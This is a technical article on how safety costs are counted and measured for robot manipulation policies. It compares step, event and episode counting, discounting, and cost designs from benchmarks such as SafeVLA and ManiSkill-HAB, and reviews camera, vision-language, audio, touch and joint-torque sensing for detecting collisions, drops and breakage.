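Suppose a robot arm presses on a cabinet with 210 newtons for 0.2 seconds, and the force ceiling is 200 newtons. If each control step above the ceiling costs 1, the press costs 4 in a simulator running at 20 control steps a second and 10 in one running at 50. A cost limit of 5 per episode would therefore allow the press only in the first simulator. Counting each press once, instead of each step, gives a cost of 1 in both.

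### Steps, events, verdicts and time

The table compares the main ways of counting costs, assuming that the program records the highest force within each control step and so doesn't miss the short blow in the last column.

| Way of counting | One 0.2 s press at 210 N | Two such presses, 1 s apart | One 500 N blow, shorter than a control step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps above the ceiling, at 20 per second | 4 | 8 | 1 |
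| Steps above the ceiling, at 50 per second | 10 | 20 | 1 |
| Events | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Verdict on the episode | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Worst moment | 210 N | 210 N | 500 N |
| Time above the ceiling | 0.2 s | 0.4 s | 0.05 s or 0.02 s |

Most training methods add up the cost of every step, because a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) limits the total. Multiplying each step's cost by its length in seconds removes most of the effect of the logging rate, so a 0.2-second press counts as about 0.2 whatever the rate. But long contacts still outweigh short, hard blows unless the cost also grows with severity.

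Counting events avoids this, but it needs a rule for when one event ends and the next begins. Suppose the arm vibrates against the cabinet and the force at successive steps is 210, 190, 210, 190 and 210 newtons. If an event ends whenever the force drops below a ceiling of 200 newtons, the program counts three events. If an event ends only after the force has stayed below the ceiling for, say, a quarter of a second, it counts one. The designer should set this delay in seconds, not steps, and apply it to each contact pair separately. Otherwise, if the arm hits the cabinet and then a wineglass a tenth of a second later, the program counts only one event.

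A verdict assigns a cost of 1 to the first violation in an episode and 0 to any later ones. The average cost is the share of unsafe episodes, so a limit of 0.05 allows at most one unsafe episode in twenty, which is easy to explain to someone who must approve the robot. However, once the robot has broken one glass, breaking a second adds no cost. The training algorithm must also track whether the episode already contains a violation, because the cost of the next one depends on it.

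The severity index of Fan and colleagues uses the worst moment of each episode. A designer can turn this maximum into a sum by counting only increases over the previous maximum, starting from the force limit. With a limit of 200 newtons, forces of 210, 300, 250 and then 400 newtons add costs of 10, 90, 0 and 100, which sum to the worst excess of 200. As with a verdict, the algorithm has to remember something from earlier steps, here the maximum so far.

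Time at risk includes near misses. *ForesightSafety-VLA* calls it risk exposure time and counts the steps at which any hazard's margin is below its warning threshold:

$$\mathrm{RET}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}\big[\,q_k(s_t)<\varepsilon_k\ \text{for at least one hazard } k\,\big]$$

Here q is the margin and ε is the threshold. A step in the warning bands for both heat and force counts once in this total, though the benchmark also counts each hazard separately. The measure distinguishes a robot that skims the edge of a forbidden area from one that steers round it early, even when both finish without a violation.

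Counting the steps a gripper spends in a warning band is a doubtful training cost because it favours speed. A gripper that passes through 30 centimetres of the band at 0.1 metres per second spends 60 steps there, while one moving at 0.5 metres per second spends 12, even though the slower pass is usually safer.

### How long real violations last

Fan and colleagues measured how long violations lasted in their 22,500 recorded episodes, all at 20 control steps a second. The table gives the share of episodes with a violation, among those where the constraint applies, and the median length of the longest unbroken violation.

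| Constraint | LIBERO, episodes | LIBERO, duration | RoboCasa-365, episodes | RoboCasa-365, duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak contact force | 12.2% | 1 step | 40.3% | 4 steps |
| Bystander displacement | 9.7% | 42 steps | 4.7% | 47 steps |
| Transport tilt | 13.4% | 24 steps | 46.9% | 57 steps |
| Self-collision | 1.9% | 20 steps | 3.6% | 8 steps |

Most force violations are brief knocks. A displaced object stays displaced until the episode ends or something moves it back, so the length of the violation depends mostly on how early the robot pushed it. Under a per-step sum, nudging a salt shaker 6 millimetres one second into a ten-second episode would cost 180, while the same nudge at nine seconds would cost 20.

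In LIBERO, force violations occur in more episodes than displacements do, but displacements last longer, so counting violating steps instead of episodes can reverse their importance. Multiplying the share of episodes with a violation by the median duration gives about 0.1 violating steps per episode for force and 4 for displacement. These figures are rough because the median is barely affected by the longest violations, but a policy trained on the per-step sum would gain much more from leaving bystander objects alone than from hitting things less hard. In RoboCasa-365, the same calculation gives 1.6 steps for force and 27 for tilt.

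A designer can avoid this by counting the cost of a change of state only when the change happens. The damage model of Balaji and colleagues already does this, since an object loses health when it is damaged and a broken glass adds no further cost. The equivalent for displacement is to count one cost per object, when it first moves too far.

Counting a force violation only if it lasts a minimum time gives brief knocks even less weight. Fan and colleagues tested a two-step minimum, which removed 64 per cent of LIBERO's force violations and 30 per cent of RoboCasa's. It also cut the share of unsafe episodes for the most successful LIBERO policies from 18–28 per cent to 10–22 per cent. The top-ranked policy stayed the same in only 7 of 15 comparisons. Two steps last 100 milliseconds at the 20 steps a second used here but 40 milliseconds at 50 steps a second, so another benchmark that copied the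 rule could get different results from identical motion.

### Discounting and the length of an episode

Reinforcement learning usually gives later steps less weight. With a discount factor γ slightly below 1, the expected total cost becomes

$$J_C=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}c_t\Big]$$

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a cost at step 100 counts for 37 per cent of its value, one at step 300 for 5 per cent and one at step 600 for 0.2 per cent. A limit on the discounted total therefore barely restricts late breakage. This is a problem for manipulation, because a robot often breaks things late, when it sets an object down among others.

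These figures usually overstate the effect of discounting on learning. Many algorithms judge each action by the discounted cost from that action onwards, so a toppled glass still counts fully against the movement that toppled it. The main difficulty is delayed harm. If the robot leaves a mug on the edge of a table and the mug falls 300 steps later, only 5 per cent of the cost counts against the careless placement. The discount also depends on the control rate. Harm five seconds after an action keeps 37 per cent of its weight at 20 steps a second but only 8 per cent at 50, unless the designer raises γ to about 0.996.

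Without discounting, the total cost grows with the length of the episode. The limit of 25 that Ray and colleagues used allows one unsafe step in 40 over their 1,000-step episodes, but would allow one in eight over 200 steps. Dividing the cost by the number of steps corrects for episode length, but the robot can then improve its score by taking longer. Ten unsafe steps are 10 per cent of a 100-step episode but 2.5 per cent of a 400-step one.

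Ending the episode at the first violation also lowers the total cost. An arm that would hit the shelf twelve times on its way to the goal has a cost of 12 if the episode continues, but 1 if the first hit ends it. The arm then meets a limit of 2 that it would otherwise have exceeded, even though its behavior is no safer. A designer who ends episodes this way should therefore set the limit well below 1 and read it as the share of episodes that may end in a violation.

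Ending an episode when a violation occurs can give the robot a reason to commit one. Suppose a displaced object costs 1 per step, hitting the cabinet costs 1 and ends the episode, and the robot nudges the salt shaker out of place with 100 steps left. Continuing adds a cost of 100, whereas hitting the cabinet adds 1. The robot loses any reward it could still have earned, but with a high enough Lagrange multiplier, the lower cost would outweigh that loss. Counting the salt shaker's displacement only once removes this incentive.

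### SafeVLA's cumulative cost

The best-known cumulative cost for a VLA comes from SafeVLA (Zhang et al., NeurIPS 2025). A mobile robot in simulated homes must find an object, pick one up from a surface in front of it, or fetch one, which combines both tasks. Each episode lasts at most 600 steps.

The cost covers five kinds of hazard, counted in two ways. For corners and dangerous equipment, every violating step adds 1. The other three kinds unfold over several steps, and the program adds 1 at the last step of the violating segment. The last two columns give each kind's average cost per episode for SafeVLA and for FLaRe, a method that trains the same starting policy for task success alone. The totals are close to those in the object-finding task.

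| Hazard | When the program records it | Charge | FLaRe | SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner | The robot collides in a spot with little free floor around it | Every step | 7.79 | 0.535 |
| Blind spot | It hits something that it saw recently but can't see now | Last step | 3.73 | 1.09 |
| Fragile collection | It touches and disturbs an object in a dense cluster | Last step | 0.25 | 0.025 |
| Critical point | An object that a tiny test push would shift falls or moves | Last step | 0.22 | 0.055 |
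| Dangerous equipment | It touches something on a list that includes gas canisters and handsaws | Every step | 0.02 | 0.065 |
| Total | | | 12.01 | 1.77 |

One unit of this cost means that one action triggered one of the five rules. The robot chooses from 20 preset actions, such as driving 20 centimetres, turning 6 or 30 degrees, or moving its arm 2 or 10 centimetres, so a unit has no fixed force, energy or duration. An example log shows the robot trying to drive into the same door at two successive steps. Ten such attempts in a tight corner would add 10 to the cost, while sweeping one cluster of glasses off a table would add 1.

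Corners and blind spots make up 96 per cent of FLaRe's total cost, which therefore mostly measures the robot bumping into things as it drives around. Damage to fragile or precariously placed objects also fell by a similar proportion, from 0.47 to 0.08 per episode.

Zhang and colleagues report substantial reductions in every category, but their policy averaged 0.065 steps per episode in contact with dangerous equipment, compared with 0.02 for FLaRe. Over 200 test episodes, that would be 13 steps compared with 4, too few to show that training made this hazard worse. However, the single limit on combined cost did not specifically prevent an increase in this category.

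On the object-finding task, FLaRe's cost was 11.6, so the limit, 20 per cent of that, was about 2.3. The paper's formula discounts costs, and training uses γ = 0.99, but the multiplier probably depends on the undiscounted sum. With discounting, 11.6 violations spread evenly over 600 steps would give a cost of only 1.9, so a policy could meet the limit without any safety training.

The results on homes that the robot had not seen in training were as follows.

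| Task | Cost, FLaRe | Cost, SafeVLA | Success, FLaRe | Success, SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 12.356 | 1.854 | 82.2% | 86.5% |
| Pick up an object | 7.076 | 0.372 | 91.2% | 92.8% |
| Fetch an object | 43.364 | 8.084 | 60.5% | 63.7% |

The paper's headline reduction of 83.58 per cent is the fall in the sum of the three costs, from 62.8 for FLaRe to 10.3 for SafeVLA. Fetching accounts for more than two thirds of FLaRe's sum, so it largely determines that percentage. The average of the three separate reductions is 87 per cent. Another table in the paper gives a different fetching cost for SafeVLA, 8.984, so one of the two figures is presumably a misprint.

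Subtracting the costs from FLaRe's reward worked less well. In the object-finding task, it lowered the cost to 4.755 but also reduced the success rate to 75 per cent. In the pick-up task, it raised the cost slightly.

The gap was widest in scenes that Zhang and colleagues built with unfamiliar goals and instructions, where almost every attempt failed. FLaRe's average cost was 71.68 and SafeVLA's was 2.20. SafeVLA often stopped moving once it found no way forward, whereas FLaRe kept colliding. Since the total grows with every further step, some of the difference reflects how long each robot kept trying. Giving up is the right thing for a household robot to do when it can't complete the task, but these figures don't show how carefully SafeVLA moves when it does move.

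Despite its name, SafeVLA-Bench, by Fan and colleagues, has no connection with SafeVLA, and they didn't score the SafeVLA policy. The two papers' results can't be converted into each other, because a cost of 1.854 is a number of violations per episode and a safety rate of 80 per cent is a share of episodes.

### Adding up newtons

ManiSkill-HAB, the household benchmark by Shukla and colleagues, adds up collision force instead of counting violations. An attempt fails if the total passes 5,000 newtons when the robot is picking up an object, 7,500 when placing one, or 10,000 when opening or closing a door or drawer. In a stricter test with a limit of 1,400 newtons, success rates for picking and placing fell by 5 to 20 per cent. Shukla and colleagues describe this limit as a measure of safe execution under industry safety standards.

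The figure comes from a study of automatic doors, *Safeguarding Crushing Points by Limitation of Forces* (Mewes and Mauser, 2003). In it, 85 healthy adults let doors close on their hands or hips and rated each impact as well bearable, bearable or not bearable. Most rated a peak of 1,400 newtons on the hip as bearable or better. Three volunteers had bruises the day after impacts of 1,600 newtons, the highest force tested. The European standard for power-operated doors then included limits of 1,400 newtons for hips and 400 newtons for hands.

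In the door study, 1,400 newtons is the highest force in one impact on one part of the body. In ManiSkill-HAB, it is a total over an episode of up to 200 steps, or ten seconds. A robot that rests against a shelf with slightly more than 7 newtons for all 200 steps would exceed it. A total is at least as large as its largest term, so a robot that stays under 1,400 newtons has also kept every logged force under the limit for hips. But a single blow of 1,300 newtons would pass, although it is more than three times the limit for hands.

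Because a sum of forces grows with the number of readings, the same contact can also pass or fail the strict limit depending on the logging rate. An arm that leans on a worktop with 20 newtons for one second adds 400 newtons to the total at 20 readings a second, which is well within the limit, and 2,000 newtons at the benchmark's 100 physics steps a second, which exceeds it. The total is in newtons but isn't a force, and it doesn't correspond to any measurement of what a body or a cabinet can withstand. An impulse avoids the dependence on the logging rate but would still need its own limit.

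The door research is a better model for a robot's cost because it separates short forces from lasting ones. When a door hits someone, the force rises to a brief peak and then, if the motor doesn't reverse at once, settles at a lower level. IFA's *Crushing forces of power operated doors* (2015), a summary from the German accident insurers' research institute, reports that the German rules of the time set a threshold of 150 newtons for static force, and that the study proposed separate limits for dynamic force. A robot benchmark could likewise count one cost event when a peak exceeds a high limit and another when the force stays above a lower limit for longer than a set time. The result would hardly depend on how often the program reads the force, provided that it keeps the peaks.

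## Can cameras, microphones and touch sensors detect drops, spills and breakage?

A simulator can lower a wineglass's health score after every knock, but no sensor on a real robot measures damage directly. In the real-arm trial by Balaji and colleagues, people watched the attempts and judged the damage. This works for a few dozen attempts but not for the thousands that training or a large evaluation needs. Engineers therefore train detectors that infer a drop, a spill or a crack from images, sound or touch.

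Recall and precision measure how well such a detector works. Recall is the share of real events it catches, and precision is the share of its alarms that are correct.

### Cameras

In *RoboVAD*, Dura, Balmuş and Ionescu (2026) filmed 1,078 attempts by a small, human-operated robot arm at five tasks, such as stacking cubes and pouring rice. They marked by hand every frame in which something went wrong, which gave 1,570 events of five kinds: failed grasps, drops, collisions, misplaced objects and objects that stayed in the gripper when they should have been released. Two of them separately labelled the same 50 attempts and agreed completely on which contained a mistake, but less closely on the exact frames.

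Their detector works on optical flow, an estimate of how each part of the image moves from one frame to the next. A convolutional network, which looks for local patterns in space and time, turns six flow frames into a score. They trained one version on normal and faulty attempts and another only on normal ones, so that the second flags unusual motion. The table gives the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen faulty frame scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, which would be 50 per cent for guessing.

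| What the training data lacked | Trained on normal and faulty attempts | Trained on normal attempts only |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.6% | 73.6% |
| The kind of mistake | 69.0% | 79.6% |
| The task | 72.0% | 65.6% |
| Both | 66.7% | 67.4% |

The mistakes in the training data were drops and failed grasps, and the unfamiliar mistakes were collisions and misplaced objects. A detector that recognises drops well may therefore recognise collisions poorly. The first version did no better than guessing when given ordinary colour images instead of optical flow, even on familiar tasks and mistakes.

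These labels also record mistakes rather than damage. Dura and colleagues call a mistake "major" if the robot needs extra actions to finish the task, so dropping a cube is major, but chipping a bowl without interrupting the task is not. None of the five kinds of mistake is breakage or spilling, although one of the tasks is pouring.

Other detectors check only whether the robot completed its task. *Diagnose, Correct, and Learn from Manipulation Failures via Visual Symbols* (2025) defines failure as leaving the task incomplete. Under this definition, if the task is to put a cereal box on a shelf, an attempt that does so but knocks over a wineglass counts as successful.

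*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) uses a vision-language model to judge whether an object the robot should avoid has been touched, moved, tilted, toppled, spilled or broken. The model sees images from two cameras, both taken at the same moment. These can show that a bottle is lying on its side, but not that an upright bottle has moved 5 centimetres. Adding an image from the start of the episode would help the model detect such movement.

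Water spills are hard to detect with ordinary cameras because water is transparent. *Detecting spills using thermal imaging, pretrained deep learning models* (2025) uses a heat camera instead, but its experiments excluded other heat sources, such as people walking past, and a kitchen also has kettles and hobs. According to *Robot Pouring* (2025), detecting a spill is easier for a robot than measuring its size, which may require counting rice grains. A spill cost for a real robot is therefore likely to be 0 or 1, so spilling a few grains counts the same as spilling a whole cupful.

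### Vision-language models as safety monitors

A general vision-language model needs no training on drops or collisions, so it may be easy to set up as a monitor. Wang and colleagues tested such models with TouchSafeBench, which takes its clips from 2,940 simulated indoor episodes with a robot and a person. Each clip consists of images from three moments. In the first task, the model decides whether the robot is safe, touching the scene (such as furniture or a wall) or touching the person. In the second, it predicts whether the robot will hit the scene, the person or neither within about a second. The simulator's contact record supplies the correct answers. Each task has 450 clips, divided equally between the three answers, so random guessing is right a third of the time.

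The table shows the results with all four camera views. Macro-F1 combines precision and recall for each of the three answers, then averages the scores. The last column covers clips in which the robot passes close to the person without colliding.

| Monitor | Present collision, macro-F1 | Early warning, macro-F1 | False alarms on near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 56.2% | 47.5% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.2% | 48.9% | 70.0% |
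| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 46.3% | 40.8% | 34.0% |
| One human expert | 74.1% | 75.3% | 22.2% |

No model came close to the human, who was also far from perfect. Gemini Robotics-ER, which Google trained for robotics, raised fewer false alarms but was no better at telling the three situations apart. Adding depth images didn't reliably help either. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the models' failure to relate the depths to the size and position of the robot's body.

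Collisions with the scene were the hardest to recognise, with the models catching 21 per cent of them averaged over all settings, compared with 39 per cent of collisions with the person. In one clip a wall filled the view of the gripper camera, and the model still labelled the clip "safe", with the explanation that the robot's body was behind the camera. The low rate for scene collisions matters for manipulation, where most contacts are with furniture and objects. Newer models may do better, but the images are part of the difficulty. The human expert was also poor at spotting scene contact with only the views from the robot's arm and the person's head, because a light touch leaves no visible trace.

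The weakness also appears with real recordings. GPT-5.5 watched clips of a robot among walking people and had to tell safe situations from those where a person was within a metre of the robot. It was right in 52 per cent of clips, where guessing gives 50. Its distance estimates hardly matched the measured distances.

Speed is another obstacle. *HomeSafe-Bench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 438 videos of household robots doing something dangerous, some from a simulator and some from a video generator. The paper's monitor, HD-Guard, uses a small model to watch continuously and a larger one to check doubtful scenes. It still took 3.1 seconds on average to respond, while a glass that slides off a 90-centimetre worktop hits the floor in 0.43 seconds. Such a monitor could label recordings afterwards but would respond too late to stop the fall.

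The detection rates in that test are high, but many of the alarms were badly timed. The best open model, InternVL3.5-8B, raised an alarm in 97 per cent of the videos. The alarm came before the robot had started to do anything dangerous in 54 per cent of the videos, and during the best period for intervening in only 22 per cent. Every video contains a hazard, so a monitor that always raised an alarm would have a detection rate of 100 per cent.

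### Microphones

Cracking and slipping produce vibrations that a sensor on the gripper can detect even when the hand hides the object. In *SAFE*, Wang, Kamat and Bhansali (2026) attached two thin plastic films, which produce a voltage when they vibrate, to one finger of a flexible gripper. The sensing parts cost about $84.

For the fracture labels, the gripper slowly tightened on an eggshell or a potato chip until it broke, while a camera filmed at 240 frames a second. A program picked out the loud moments, and a person used the video to mark each as a fracture or ordinary noise. For the slip labels, the arm lifted bottles and cups with a fixed grip, and a person marked whether each one slid. This produced 1,499 half-second windows from 252 grasps.

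A program reduces each window to 79 numbers, such as loudness, the energy in different frequency bands and the motor current. A series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before, then classifies the window as normal, slip or fracture. On grasps left out of training, the classifier caught 90 per cent of the fracture windows, and 81 per cent of its fracture alarms were correct. For slip, the figures were 91 and 92 per cent. A convolutional network did worse, probably because there was little data.

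The team also used the classifier to control the grip. The gripper starts gently, tries a small lift and grips 20 per cent harder if the object slips. If it detects a fracture while tightening, it stops. This succeeded in 91 per cent of 46 attempts, compared with 72 per cent for a fixed gentle grip and 61 per cent for a fixed firm one. Most of the gain seems to come from detecting slip. The fixed gentle grip lifted all ten eggshells without breaking them and did as well as the adaptive one on the chips, so these trials provide little evidence about the value of fracture detection. Because it detects a crack only after it forms, it can only stop the gripper from making the crack worse.

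Sound can also help prevent a spill. In *Towards the Vision-Sound-Language-Action Paradigm* (2026), a robot pours water into an opaque container and has to listen to judge when the water reaches a given level, then stop. Consecutive audio clips of the pouring are almost the same, so the robot needs to track how the sound changes over time.

Noise is a bigger problem than hardware when detecting contact by sound. *MicCheck* (2025) uses an ordinary wireless pin microphone as a contact sensor. *Audio-Visual Contact Classification for Tree Structures in Agriculture* (2025) trained on sounds from a hand-held probe, but the same microphone on the robot also picked up the arm's motors and a diesel generator. It found sound better for detecting contact and images better for identifying what the robot had touched. A cost that allows some contact pairs and forbids others would need both sound and images.

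### Touch

Touch sensors detect slip better than any other harm-related event. *SlipSense* (Jian, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) combined a fingertip grid of 32 × 32 pressure sensors, read 240 times a second, with an accelerometer that measures vibration 8,000 times a second.

The labels are unusually precise. A motorised stand pulled each object through the closed gripper at a known speed and recorded its position to 0.02 millimetres. Slip counted as starting once the object had moved 0.07 millimetres, so people didn't have to judge the moment by eye. The data cover 37 objects and 1.4 million sensor frames. One network processes the pressure images and another processes the vibrations. An attention layer, which learns which parts of one signal matter for interpreting the other, combines the two. The output is "no contact", "no slip" or "slip".

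| Input | Macro-F1 | Frames wrongly marked as slip |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure only | 83.5% | 7.5% |
| Vibration only | 81.6% | 2.1% |
| Both | 96.8% | 1.3% |

Pressure sensors and accelerometers fail in different situations. Tightening the grip changes the pressure pattern much as slip does, and a bump to the gripper shakes the accelerometer. A detector that combined the two caught 76 per cent of slips within 23 milliseconds, including computing time. The slowest slips took longest to detect.

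The detector also worked on a multi-fingered robot hand without further training, though its macro-F1 fell to 87 per cent with three fingers. In 100 trials, people tried to pull objects from the hand's grasp. The detector caught every slip with no false alarms, and the hand kept hold of the object in 95 trials. The hand reached full grip force about 50 milliseconds after detection. An object in free fall drops about 2.6 centimetres in 73 milliseconds, so the method should save an object that starts to slide but not one that has left the fingers. The objects were mostly cables, connectors, tools and material samples. Jian and colleagues have yet to measure performance while the arm moves, and they didn't test whether the tighter grip would damage a fragile object.

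Touch sensors don't register what happens away from the fingers. *Multimodal Anomaly Detection for Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) therefore combines video with the arm's joint torques and the gripper's position. Its recordings contain only 17 failures, including a dropped cup and several collisions, too few to estimate a detection rate reliably.

### SafeDojo: predicting a collision before it happens

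A training method needs a cost for movements that the robot has not yet made. In *SafeDojo*, the policy practises inside a video model, which generates the camera images that would follow from each movement. The cost comes from the safety head, a small network that predicts contact during this practice. The head has about a million parameters, compared with 14 billion in the video model.

The head takes as inputs the video model's compressed description of the current scene and the eight planned movements. It learns to give high probabilities to steps with contact and low ones to the rest, using yes-or-no contact labels from SafeLIBERO's simulator. Whole episodes, a fifth of the total, are held out for testing so that neighbouring moments of one collision can't appear in both the training and test data. On scenes generated by the video model, the AUC ranged from 91 per cent for the longest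 tasks to 97 per cent for the spatial ones.

The cost of an attempt is the average of its 16 highest step probabilities, so that long safe stretches don't dilute a dangerous moment. If 16 of 240 steps have a contact probability of 0.9 and the rest have 0, the cost is 0.9, whereas averaging over all the steps would give 0.06. A very short knock can still stay well below the limit of 0.2, since one step with certain contact gives a cost of only 1/16, or about 0.06.

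The table shows results on SafeLIBERO with obstacles near the target. All four policies started from the same VLA. The last column averages the paper's results for the 16 tasks.

| Policy | Success | Success without collision | Episodes without collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 52.1% | 39.0% | 63.9% |
| AEGIS filter | 32.4% | 28.5% | 81.5% |
| SafeVLA's method | 54.3% | 45.0% | 71.3% |
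| SafeDojo | 64.5% | 53.3% | 72.8% |

SafeDojo had the highest rate of success without collision, but its lead over SafeVLA's method came mostly from finishing more tasks. The two avoided collisions about equally often, though SafeDojo averaged 11 steps in contact per episode and SafeVLA's method averaged 16. Both succeeded without collision about 50 per cent of the time when obstacles were further along the path, a placement absent from their training.

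The difference was larger on physical arms, where SafeDojo completed 70 per cent of 50 attempts without touching the obstacle, compared with 36 per cent for SafeVLA's method. Removing the safety head lowered collision-free success from 48 to 38 per cent on one simulated task. If that test used 50 episodes, as the main results appear to, the difference is only five episodes. The head also doesn't measure severity, because its labels don't distinguish light contact from a hard impact.

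### Why most breakage alarms can be wrong

Suppose that a robot breaks something in 1 episode out of 200. A detector catches 95 per cent of breakages and raises a false alarm in 2 per cent of clean episodes. This sounds like a good detector. Over 20,000 episodes, it would give these results:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something broke | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Nothing broke | 398 | 19,502 | 19,900 |
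| Total | 493 | 19,507 | 20,000 |

Only 95 of the 493 alarms are correct, or about 19 per cent. The general formula is

$$P(\text{breakage}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{r\,p}{r\,p+f\,(1-p)}$$

where p is the share of episodes with a breakage, r the recall and f the false-alarm rate. Catching every breakage would raise the share of correct alarms only to 20 per cent. Cutting false alarms to 0.5 per cent of clean episodes would raise it to about 49 per cent.

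This problem doesn't show in published precision figures because test sets contain so many failures. About a fifth of the windows that Wang, Kamat and Bhansali collected contain a fracture, and their classifier wrongly marked 5.7 per cent of the normal windows as fractures. If only 1 window in 200 contained a fracture, its precision would fall from 81 to about 7 per cent. Precision in practice might be higher, since many of the normal windows were loud moments chosen because they might have been fractures.

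Requiring two detectors to agree can greatly reduce false alarms, but only if they make different mistakes. If two detectors like the one in the example made fully independent errors, 92 per cent of their joint alarms would be correct, and together they would still catch 90 per cent of breakages. If the second also raised a false alarm in half of the cases where the first did, because both reacted to the same clatter of cutlery, only 31 per cent of joint alarms would be correct.

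The detector is still useful for finding breakages, since a person can check the 493 flagged recordings far more easily than all 20,000. It is much less useful for comparing policies, because halving the true breakage rate would only reduce the share of episodes with alarms from 2.5 to 2.2 per cent.

### Harm that no sensor shows at once

An egg with a hairline crack looks the same in a video as an intact one. Cracks can give off high-frequency vibrations before any visible failure, so a microphone might detect a crack that a camera misses. The classifier that Wang, Kamat and Bhansali trained probably wouldn't, because they took its labels from video. A faint crack that made a sound but didn't show on camera would be labeled "normal", which would train the classifier to ignore that sound. Holding each egg up to a bright light after the squeeze would give better labels.

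Bruised fruit is even harder to detect, because soft flesh gives way without a sharp crack and the brown patch may appear only hours later. The same team trained on two brittle foods and left other kinds of damage to future work. Liquid in electronics is also hard to detect. A camera can record water on a laptop's keyboard but not underneath it, and the laptop may work for days before it fails.

A camera can miss visible damage when the robot blocks its view. *RoboProbe* (2026), a benchmark for video models of robots, found that the robot's hand hid at least half of a held object's outline at some point in 30 per cent of 802 videos. The arm can also block the camera's view of a bottle that its elbow knocks over. A second camera on the other side would help with the bottle, and a microphone in the room would pick up the crash but wouldn't show which object broke.

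When damage is hidden, a designer can penalize its cause instead, such as a drop or a grip above an egg's estimated cracking force. Detecting such a grip requires force sensing. Alternatively, the designer can inspect the objects afterwards, for example by cutting open a peach the next day or switching on a laptop a week later. Inspection is more reliable, but it gives one result for the whole episode and doesn't identify the movement that did the damage.

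## What is lost when real sensors replace the simulator?

A simulator identifies both bodies in every contact and gives the force between them. A real arm has only a few sensors, each measuring the combined effect of many contacts. Some costs designed in simulation are therefore less accurate on hardware, and others cannot be computed.

Losing the simulator's exact forces matters only for some uses of a cost. A policy trained entirely in simulation can learn from those forces and then run on an arm with no force sensor. Real measurements are needed to score a physical robot, train a policy on it or trigger an alarm.

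### Force at the wrist

A wrist force-torque sensor sits between the arm's last joint and the gripper. According to the survey *Learning Physical Interaction* (2026), it contains a slightly elastic structure that bends or twists under load. A calibration converts this deformation into three forces and three torques. The reading includes forces on everything beyond the sensor, so it can measure the force when a held cereal box presses against a shelf.

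The sensor misses contacts on the rest of the arm. *UKF-Based Sensor Fusion for Joint-Torque Sensorless Humanoid Robots* (2024) describes a similar sensing gap in a humanoid's leg. When a person pushed the leg at a point its force sensors didn't cover, a controller that should have yielded pushed back instead.

It also misses squeezing, because the pushes of two opposing fingers cancel and only the object's weight reaches the wrist.

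The reading contains more than contact force:

$$F_{\text{read}}=F_{\text{contact}}+m\,(g-a)+b$$

Here m is the mass of the gripper and whatever it holds, g is gravity, a is the hand's acceleration and b is the sensor's zero error. Suppose a program sets the reading to zero while a 0.7 kg gripper points straight down. When the hand turns on its side, the weight acts along a different axis of the sensor, and the program logs 9.7 newtons although nothing has touched the gripper. The false reading can rise to about 20 newtons if the gripper is also holding the 0.5 kg mug and accelerating at 5 metres per second squared. An error of that size is harmless with a 200-newton ceiling, but it exceeds DamageSim's 15-newton threshold for a wineglass.

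To isolate the contact force, the robot must subtract the weight and inertia of the gripper and the object from every sensor reading, which requires their masses and centres of gravity. A household robot rarely knows an object's mass beforehand, but it can estimate the mass by lifting the object and holding it still.

The zero error also drifts, for instance as the sensor warms up. A drift of 1 newton hardly affects a peak-force limit, but over ten seconds it adds 10 N·s to an impulse, 20 times the impulse of the mug's knock against the shelf. A program that measures impulse should therefore reset the zero just before each contact and stop integrating when the contact ends.

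### Force from the joints

Some arms, including the Franka models common in research, have a torque sensor in each joint, between the gearbox and the link it moves. Most of the torque there goes into holding up and moving the arm itself. A momentum observer subtracts that part using a model of the arm:

$$\hat\tau_{\text{ext}}(t)=K\Big[p(t)-p(0)-\int_0^t\big(\tau-g(q)+C^{\top}\dot q+\hat\tau_{\text{ext}}\big)\,ds\Big]$$

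Here p is the arm's momentum, τ the measured joint torques, g(q) the torques due to gravity, and Cᵀq̇ a correction for how the moving joints affect one another. The integral is the momentum that the known torques and the current estimate should have produced. Any remaining momentum must come from an outside contact or an error in the model. *Steerable and Reactive Grasping Through Modular Design with a Three-Point Interface* (2026) points out that the formula needs no acceleration measurement. The gain K sets how quickly the estimate follows the true torque.

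The gain strongly affects the estimate for short knocks. With K at 50 per second, the estimate for a 250-newton blow lasting 2 milliseconds peaks at only about 24 newtons and fades over about the next 20 milliseconds, so the blow would not register as exceeding a 200-newton ceiling. The area under the estimate is still 0.5 N·s, as it is for the true force. If the arm's model is accurate, this filtering preserves an impulse cost but not a peak-force cost. A higher gain would preserve more of the peak but also let through more noise.

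The pattern of joint torques also shows roughly where the contact is. According to *Real Time Collision Detection and Identification for Robotic Manipulators* (2018), the torque estimate is close to zero in free motion, and a collision changes it only for the joints between the base and the point of contact. The exact point and force are harder to recover. *Contact Sensing via Joint Torque Sensors and a Force/Torque Sensor* (2025) gives the example of a two-joint leg moving in a plane, where a contact has three unknowns (two force components and a position) but the joints supply only two readings.

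In *Adaptive Motion Planning via Contact-Based Intent Inference for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025), a program estimated contact forces while people pushed and tapped several links of a moving Franka arm. The joint torques implied by those estimates differed from the measured torques by 0.665 newton-metres on average. This is an indirect check of the force estimates, because covering the arm with force sensors was impractical.

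The force error that results from such a torque error depends on the arm's posture. With a forearm 0.4 metres long, an error of 0.665 newton-metres at the elbow corresponds to about 1.7 newtons for a sideways push at the hand. If the arm is nearly straight, with the elbow 2 centimetres off the line between shoulder and hand, the same torque error corresponds to 33 newtons along the arm. The force estimate is therefore least accurate in the posture where the arm can push hardest, and where even a light arm can crush a person's head against a wall.

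*ForceHarness* (2026), which gives force feedback to a general AI model controlling a Franka arm without a wrist sensor, deals with this by ending the episode when the arm gets close to such a posture. It also ends the episode if more than 3 newton-metres of joint torque remain unexplained after the program fits a force and torque at the hand. This check is possible because the arm has seven joint torques, while the force and torque at the hand have six components. The unexplained torque could come from a contact on the forearm or an error in the model of the arm.

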